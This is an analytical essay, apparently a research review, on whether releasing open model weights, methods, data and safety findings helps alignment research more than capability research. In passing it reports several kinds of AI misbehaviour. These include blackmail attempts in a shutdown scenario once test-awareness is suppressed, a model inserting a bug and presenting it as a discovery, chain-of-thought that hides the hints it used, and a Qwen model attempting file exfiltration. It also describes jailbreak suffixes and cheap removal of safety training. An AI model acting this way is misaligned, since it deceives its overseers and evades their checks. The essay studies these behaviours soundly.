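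The toxicity ranking needs only the text of the training data, yet using it to remove pairs achieved most of the reduction in harmful replies that the activation ranking did. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the toxicity ranking did better, leaving 3.48% harmful replies against 5.13% for the activation ranking. For this fault, access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to the activations. Someone with only the weights could not have produced either ranking or confirmed the cause by retraining from the earlier checkpoint.

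Xiao and Aranguri say that Olmo is the only recent, competitive family of models released with everything this method needs. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists other studies that relied on the institute's data. In one, researchers used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Ai2 is promoting its own work, but Xiao and Aranguri's experience supports its point. This kind of alignment research currently depends on one non-profit continuing to release such models.

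### Full access inside a company

A company's staff can also study models that outsiders never see. OpenAI keeps a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o for internal tests. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this version sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and that fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made the problem worse. An outsider could not have found this fault or tested what makes it worse.

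Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, shows what staff can do with the internals of a commercial model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, turns the activations at a given layer into a list of words that the model is inclined to produce, either immediately or later. They make a tiny change to the activations, calculate how it alters the model's final layer, and average the result over 1,000 texts. That gives a matrix J for each layer, and the list comes from

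lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

where h is the activations at that layer and norm rescales them. W_U is the matrix the model itself uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a well-known test in which the model works as an email assistant. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens returned words such as "leverage" and "threatening". It also returned "fake" and "fictional" early in the text, which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as artificial. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words from the activations and ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

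| | Normal model | With the directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

This is the clearest measurement so far of what a text-based test can miss. A tester who saw no blackmail in 180 independent runs could normally conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1.7%. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, but some companies hide such reasoning from customers. A tester who could read it would have reason to distrust the result, but still wouldn't know what a better test would find.

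The 7% is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail someone in real use, because no customer uses the altered model and removing a set of directions may have side effects. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The lens finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it would show all strategic reasoning.

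The lens method is public, and the website Neuronpedia has results for open-weight models. Outsiders can therefore look for the same patterns in those models, but not in Claude. They also couldn't have taken part in Anthropic's checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one of those checks, the model failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens returned "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception.

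### Whether an API is enough

Millidge was mostly right if "align" means changing a model's behaviour and "API" means text alone. A customer can write better prompts or filter the outputs, but neither changes the model. He was wrong if "API" includes fine-tuning services. He also underestimated how useful it is to find faults, because someone else can fix them. When Anthropic reports a problem in an OpenAI model, OpenAI can try to fix it because it has the weights.

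Text access to closed models also helps researchers study open ones. Xiao and Aranguri used xAI's Grok 4.1 to write 8,000 test prompts and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge the replies. Costa and Vicente used GPT-4o as a judge. Without those APIs, both teams would have needed human judges or weaker models.

The experiments support his broader argument better than they support that one sentence. API users discovered or reproduced each of the fine-tuning effects, but researchers needed weights to find out what subliminal learning depends on, and training data to remove a fault at its source. With only API access, alignment researchers would know about many failures but would not understand most of them.

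### The argument for the most capable models

Millidge's argument assumes that open models are good enough to learn from. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the statement that also describes its publication policy, argues that serious safety research has to work with the most capable models. It gives several reasons:

- Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
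- Some safety methods, including Constitutional AI and debate, work only if the model is capable enough to criticise and argue well.
- Researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence of it will have to come from large models.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it justifies training the models the company sells. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. The argument implies that more alignment researchers should have access to the best models, whoever owns them, so it doesn't favour closed models as such.

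#### Effects that change with size

Some evidence supports Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models of different sizes to think about one thing while copying out a sentence about another. Using the lens, they found the requested subject in the activations more often in larger models. The blackmail result is more important, because a model that can't tell a test from real use can't behave better during tests, so nobody could study that problem on a model too weak to have it. Ren and colleagues also found that more capable models were worse at resisting sycophancy, so studying a weak model would make that problem look smaller than it is.

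#### Findings that carry over

Other findings do hold in more than one model. All four of Costa and Vicente's models became misaligned after training on insecure code, and the fault that Xiao and Aranguri traced appears in both the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2.

A remedy can also work on a larger model than the one it was designed for. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study, AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They could test an idea, look at the benchmark scores and try again. The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

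share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would rise to 94 with the agents' result and to 68 with the humans'. The agents' lead may owe a lot to the number of ideas they could try. Their methods also worked on alignment tests they had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

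That is encouraging, but 4.7 times is a small increase in scale. A method developed on a 7-billion-parameter model would have passed a check at about 33 billion, while the largest model in Costa and Vicente's table with a public parameter count has 397 billion. Public benchmarks also cover failures that researchers already know how to measure, so success on them does little to rule out that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

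Results don't always transfer, even between open models. Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama 3.1. Costa and Vicente dropped DeepSeek-V3.1 from their study because, after either kind of training, it answered most ordinary questions with code. After training it on insecure code, they could score only 18 of its 240 answers.

The way researchers create test cases may be a bigger obstacle than model size. Many study hidden behaviour by planting it in an open model through narrow fine-tuning. Xiao and Aranguri cite evidence that this leaves strong traces in the activations, which make the planted behaviour unrealistically easy to detect. A detection method could therefore succeed on every model altered this way and fail on an ordinary model of the same size. For this reason, they studied a fault that had arisen by accident.

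#### The models that researchers choose

Alignment researchers often don't use the best open model available. The paper on defences against emergent misalignment used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 because earlier studies had, which made the results comparable. Nief and colleagues mostly used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

Cost is another reason. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one chip. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, takes up nearly 800 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Costa and Vicente trained it through Tinker, a paid service that manages some of the LoRA settings for its customers. They were therefore using an open-weight model through an API, and some of what is hidden from OpenAI's customers was hidden from them too. Releasing more frontier models openly would not help researchers who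 can't afford to run them.

#### How much has to carry over

In the earlier invented example, a release sped up alignment research by 20% and capability research by 5%. If only a fraction t of the extra alignment work transfers to the models that matter, the useful speed-up is roughly 20% × t, so the release still helps alignment more than capabilities if t is above 25%. On the evidence above, t seems likely to exceed 25% for emergent misalignment and for the training methods that the automated researchers found. This is much less certain for models that recognise tests, which is where Anthropic's argument is strongest.

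### Substitutes for open release

A company can give outsiders more access than an ordinary API provides without publishing a model's weights. Several such arrangements exist, and they differ mostly in who chooses the research.

Competitors can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Felstead also proposes that they share reports of safety incidents, exchange alignment methods, pool computing power and build models together for safety research. He sees antitrust law as the main obstacle. American regulators might treat an agreement to pause development as a restriction on output, or object if rivals exchange commercially sensitive information. In 2024 Anthropic asked for official guidance on what is allowed. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. Testing a rival's public models and publishing the results looks less risky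 than most of the alternatives, which may be why the companies started with it.

A company can also bring researchers in, as when Chen, Wen and Kirchner did their study in the Anthropic Fellows Program. A fellowship can provide tacit knowledge as well as access, but places are limited and the company decides who gets one. Outsiders could probably repeat much of this study, since it used public benchmarks and Petri, an open-source auditing tool. They would need a model they can fine-tune and enough money to pay for capable agents.

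Government testers sometimes get more access than customers do. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber safeguards. This kind of access lets testers tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter, but it doesn't by itself let them see the model's activations.

The most ambitious offer came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could in principle repeat the blackmail experiment on a model before its release, or find out whether OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses LoRA. They would also raise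 fewer antitrust problems than rivals working together, as long as they didn't share one company's secrets with another.

If five companies each took in ten evaluators, those 50 people would be about a tenth of the roughly 510 technical safety staff who work outside the leading developers. If better access doubled what they could achieve, the output of the whole field of 600 would rise by about 8%. Capability research would hardly speed up, because no weights or methods would leave the companies. The hypothetical open release would raise the total alignment work done before the threshold by 14% if everything carried over, but by only about 5% if half of it did. So evaluators could add more to alignment work than a release if transfer is poor, and less if it is good.

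Evaluators would also do a different job. A company preparing a release wants to know quickly whether one model is safe enough to sell. Millidge was arguing for thousands of people with unrelated ideas, most of which fail. Fifty evaluators with deadlines can't replace them, but could test the ideas that work. A university group that has run a method only on Qwen could give it to an evaluator, who would try it on an unreleased Claude or GPT model and report whether it still worked.

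For that to happen, the evaluators would need access to weights and training data, time for experiments the company didn't ask for, and the right to publish results that embarrass it. If the company gave them no more access than a privileged customer gets, they could report only that the model had passed the blackmail test 180 times out of 180.

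## Release histories: how open models change the relative speed

Most outside alignment researchers have never worked at a leading company and have relied on whatever developers published. A developer can publish a model's weights, training methods, training data, or safety findings. Many releases include several of these, so people who disagree about "open source" may be thinking of different things. Under the earlier test for relative speed, a release helps if it speeds up alignment research by a larger percentage than capability research. Publishing weights could pass this test even if publishing training data does not.

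### Weights, methods, data and safety findings

| What the developer publishes | How it could speed up alignment research | How it could speed up capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Outsiders can read and edit activations, and retrain the model to test a remedy | Outsiders can build on the model, distil it or find better scaffolding for it |
| Training methods | Researchers can study how training produces a fault, and repeat it on a small model | Rivals can copy the method and skip some failed experiments |
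| Training data | Researchers can trace a behaviour to the examples that caused it | Rivals can train on the data or copy the way the developer filtered it |
| Safety findings | Other developers can fix the same fault, and outsiders can check the claim | A remedy may also make models more useful, or reveal why they perform badly |

The last column depends on who uses the release. A leading company gains little from weights that are weaker than its own, but it can apply a good training method immediately, on more chips than the inventor had. A smaller developer gains from both weights and methods, but its progress brings dangerous capabilities nearer only if it overtakes the leaders or pushes them to go faster. So while the open model is behind the leaders' models, releasing its weights should speed up the frontier less than releasing its methods.

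Data is the hardest of the four to judge because few developers publish it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for in its definition of open-source AI. Ai2 and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model are among the few developers that publish their data.

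### Llama in 2023

Meta announced Llama, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It published code and training details, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that someone leaked the weights to the public on 3 March. Meta first tried to have the copies taken down, then released Llama 2 on 18 July with weights anyone could download.

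Millidge credits the release with a wave of outside alignment work. In *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*, written eight months later, he says that almost all work on RLHF was done in large laboratories until Llama, and that outsiders had since made several notable improvements to such techniques. He also says that smaller groups had contributed to advances in sparse coding, a way of breaking activations down into simpler parts that people can interpret.

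One example from that summer came from Harvard, where Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for signs in Llama's activations of whether a statement was true. They trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the activations alone. While the model wrote an answer, they then shifted some of its activations in the direction that the classifiers associated with truth:

h′ = h + c · v

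Here h is a set of activations, v is the direction and c is the strength of the push. The push raised a fine-tuned Llama model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Researchers couldn't have done this through an ordinary API, which doesn't let users change activations.

Another result carried over to closed models. Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that made Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had built from Llama, comply with harmful requests. Because they had Vicuna's weights, they could calculate which changes to a string were most likely to help. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though much less often on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers had found a weakness in products whose weights they had never seen, and attackers could use the same method.

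Capability work followed just as quickly. In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and could follow instructions like a commercial chatbot. The fine-tuning made Llama far more usable, but OpenAI learned nothing from it about building a stronger model.

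A better case of open weights advancing capabilities is the work on longer texts. Llama could handle 2,048 tokens and failed on anything much longer, because it had never seen higher position numbers. In June 2023 a hobbyist and a team at Meta independently found that they could squeeze the positions of a long text into the range the model knew:

new position = old position × (trained length ÷ desired length)

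To handle 8,192 tokens, the model would treat position 8,000 as position 2,000. A little fine-tuning then restored most of its performance. An outside group refined the idea into a method called YaRN, which it tested on Llama 2. DeepSeek later used YaRN in DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used it in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Major developers have improved their models with a technique others developed on open weights, so closing models would slow capability research too.

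### DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025 with a report on its training methods, but did not release the training data. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts R1 at 130 days behind the first closed model to reach the same score.

The report described how DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one and gives it a reward, r. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

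advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Older methods usually trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do, and GRPO saves computation by not using one.

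Alibaba used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, for its Qwen3 models, and Ai2 based Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on a modified version. Neither needed R1's weights to do so, and DeepSeek had already described GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematics. Ai2 had published work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers in November 2024, and Moonshot reported a competing reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as R1. R1's success probably persuaded many developers that the approach was worth the money, but that influence is harder to trace than the copying of an algorithm.

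The weights also helped capability research by letting anyone distil R1's reasoning into smaller models, as DeepSeek had done with Qwen. They may have mattered less commercially. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, claims that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people do use the open models of 2026 for it. That is surely an exaggeration, but the attention R1 received probably overstated its commercial importance.

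With R1, alignment researchers could read the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI had withheld for o1. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned the hints they used. R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of the cases where it had used one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%, so a model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reached an answer. This experiment needed only the text of the reasoning, but other researchers used the weights of R1's smaller distilled versions to find directions in the activations that correspond to backtracking or expressing doubt, and could make a model do more or less of either.

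The alignment research on R1 used the model's weights and visible reasoning, while the method that rivals copied was available in a paper.

### The missing comparison

This evidence doesn't show how much later the same work would have happened without the releases. Other open models were available around the same time as Llama. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released GPT-J in 2021 and the Pythia models, with their training data and checkpoints, in spring 2023. On 5 May 2023 the company MosaicML released MPT-7B, which it said matched the smallest Llama model.

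If researchers could have done the same work on MPT-7B, the leak of Llama brought their results forward by about nine weeks. But MosaicML presented MPT-7B as an alternative to Llama that businesses could use, and might not have released it then if Llama had stayed private. The nine-week gain would also apply to capability work such as YaRN, so it doesn't by itself favour alignment or capability research. Researchers who needed a larger model would have waited longer.

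Moonshot's report came out too soon after R1 to be a response to it, which suggests that R1's method would have spread without it. It is less clear whether another developer would have published the weights of such a strong reasoning model. Without R1, alignment researchers might have lost more time than capability researchers, but that depends on a judgement about what other companies would have done.

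### How bond markets reacted

Björkegren's study compares 47 AI model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. It adds open-weight models to a 2025 study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that the yields on long-term US government bonds (the annual return a bond offers at its current price) fell around the release of leading AI models, almost all of them closed.

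He looked at the 15 trading days on either side of each release. Some of these periods overlap, so he estimated the contributions of both kinds of release together:

daily change in yield = trend + effect of nearby open releases + effect of nearby closed releases + remainder

The daily effects add up to a fall of 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in 30-year bond yields around a typical closed release, and a rise of 11 to 15 around a typical open one. The difference between the two, 27 to 30 basis points, is statistically stronger than the rise around open releases, which in some checks was indistinguishable from the normal trend. With all the releases pooled, the effect was close to zero.

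Open models also tend to be weaker than closed ones, and more of them come from China. To check whether these differences could explain the pattern, Björkegren split the releases by performance, distance from the frontier and, for open models, country. None of the splits produced a consistent difference.

Higher yields after open releases are hard to interpret. In the theory behind the study, people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, so either belief would push yields up. The higher yields could therefore reflect more hope or more fear, or they could mean that open models lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects. The method also assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bond prices.

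The study doesn't measure alignment research, so it doesn't show which field gains more. Its closest measure of the speed of capabilities progress is a comparison with forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, of when general AI will arrive. The forecasts shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases, which is weak evidence that open releases are relevant to capabilities. But a forecast can move because a release reveals how far the field has got, even if the release doesn't speed the field up.

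### The gap in late 2026

Several estimates are now relevant to Millidge's first condition for changing his mind, that open models outcompete those of the leading laboratories. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability and has another index for cyber skills, which it reports in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses short cyber tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. Raschka compares scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

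| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its figures the gap narrowed. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap widened slightly between October and May. The estimates use different tests and models, and together they don't show a clear trend.

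The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If each new open leader arrived 64 days behind and held the lead for 90 days, the average lag would be 64 + 45 = 109 days.

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public benchmarks with private ones, concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. The post also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, objects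 that standard tests give models only simple tools, unlike the coding software that developers train them to use. A company may also have had a stronger model for months before selling it, in which case every estimate based on release dates is too low.

Open models lead on some tasks. Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 59.6 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to results published by Alibaba and reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Mozilla reports that the earlier Kimi K3 went straight to first place in a ranking of website code based on developers' blind votes. But on Raschka's index, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Open models are not outcompeting the leaders overall, so Millidge's first condition has not been met, though it is much closer than in 2023.

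His broader requirement of "a significant margin" is harder to apply without a figure. It also conflicts with another part of his argument, because alignment researchers learn more about frontier models from an open model that resembles them. A large gap between open and frontier models limits the harm from faster capability research but makes alignment findings less likely to carry over to frontier models. The four-month gap may be a fairly good compromise, but nobody chose it and it could soon change.

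Millidge also described a danger that could arise before open models take the lead. Existing models may have abilities that nobody has yet learned to bring out, which he calls an overhang. If enough people experiment with an open model slightly behind the frontier, it could then improve faster than a closed one. Open-weight models are already heavily used on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many developers' models. In August 2026 they made up eight of the ten most used there by volume of text, according to Mozilla, which notes that the figure covers only traffic through that service. This use suggests that many people are in a position to find such improvements, but it doesn't show that they have.

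#### Agents that survive on their own

Millidge's other condition is the release of code for agents that can escape and survive, which the indices above don't measure. AISI's simulated attacks test one skill such an agent would need, breaking into a network without help. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of a 32-step attack and then stalled, although the network had no active defenders. To survive, an agent would also have to pay for computing power, copy itself and avoid being shut down.

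There are smaller warning signs. Stan reports that in October the Canadian company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. That falls well short of independent survival. The most serious known break-in by AI agents, at Hugging Face in July, involved OpenAI's closed models, which fits Millidge's expectation that the large laboratories would build dangerous agents first. The available evidence doesn't show that this condition has been met, but that evidence is much more limited than the evidence on the capability gap.

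### Meta and Alibaba reconsider

The supply of open models depends on a few companies, which can change their release policies. Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, in April 2026 only through an API. It then partly reversed that decision by releasing a smaller open-weight model in August and an open-weight, 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

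Alibaba has moved the other way, towards closed weights. In July it promised to publish the weights of its flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). In August TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that the company planned to take a share of large businesses' revenue from its next open-weight model. Alibaba then released Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights. It had done the same with Qwen3-Max in September 2025, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API.

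These decisions fit the economic argument that a company with little to lose has the least reason to avoid openness. A company that hopes to sell its best model has a reason to keep its weights private, but may still publish the weights of smaller models to attract developers. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reports that Alibaba has promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models, but has not said when it will release them or how large they will be.

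Smaller models may matter more than flagships for alignment research, since outside researchers often choose them anyway. At two bytes per parameter, the open version of Muse Spark takes up about 1.6 terabytes. If companies close only their flagships, much outside alignment research can continue, but researchers will find it harder to check whether their findings hold in more capable models.

### The misuse case against open weights

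Millidge's opponents mostly worry about misuse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argues that the risks of publishing some highly capable models could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and discusses other ways to achieve the goals of openness. The 2026 International AI Safety Report stresses that developers cannot recall published weights, and that users who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards more easily.

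A company that sells access through an API can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw a model. Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot see the machines that hold copies. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which further training can undo. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, removed most of the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking again.

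There is also more concrete evidence of the harm open models could do. Software developers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. If an open model will match today's best closed one in four to seven months, defenders have about that long to use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses. This delay is valuable if defenders use it, even if Millidge is right that people will exploit a model's hidden abilities sooner or later. He compares secrecy about those abilities to relying on obscurity in computer security.

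Supporters of openness reply that open models also help to stop attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a criminal group can.

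The reply works better for software than for biology. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source and credits it with progress in interpretability. But it predicts that attack will outpace defence in the long term, because engineers can repair a computer network while human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

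Another reply, from Brooks (2025) in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, is that closed models could leave people dependent on services they can't inspect, adapt or control. He calls this digital feudalism. This argument is about who should control AI, so someone could accept it and still doubt that openness helps alignment.

Most participants have something at stake. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, benefit Nvidia by spreading demand for chips, and sustain academic research like his own. He also asks who will pay to train them. Volunteers can write software in their spare time, but they can't donate thousands of chips. If open models rely heavily on distillation from closed ones, closed companies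 are already paying for part of their development.

None of this settles whether open releases speed up alignment research more than capability research. A release could do so and still do net harm if someone used the model in a serious attack. A release can't be undone, whereas a developer who delays can still publish later, and this favours waiting. OpenAI delayed with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing a small version first and the full one months later. Meta's open version of Muse Spark came six months after the original. Such a delay hinders alignment researchers less than permanent closure would, especially as many of them already work on models more than a year old.

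### The release that best favours alignment

Of the four kinds of release, weights have the strongest evidence of favouring alignment research, at least while the open model trails the frontier. Li and Zou needed weights for their work on Llama, as did the researchers who explained subliminal learning. Leading companies have less use for such weights because they have stronger models of their own. They have still gained something, as YaRN shows, and no study has measured the benefits to alignment research and to these companies on a common scale.

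The case that openness helps alignment research more than capability research is weakest for training methods. Rival developers used GRPO to train their own models within months, while alignment researchers mostly studied models trained with it. Access to training data let Xiao and Aranguri reduce a fault at its source, but rivals can train on the same data, and too few developers publish their data to show whether doing so helps alignment or capability research more.

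In theory, publishing safety findings should favor alignment research more than releasing weights does, because many of the findings give a rival little help in building a stronger model. But some safety work has also helped capabilities. RLHF made chatbots easier to sell, and the work on induction heads helped outsiders design Hyena. Both cases are well known because they affected capabilities, so they may be unusual. When one developer quietly fixes a fault that another has described, there is often no public record of the fix, so the benefit of publishing safety findings could be much larger than the evidence shows.
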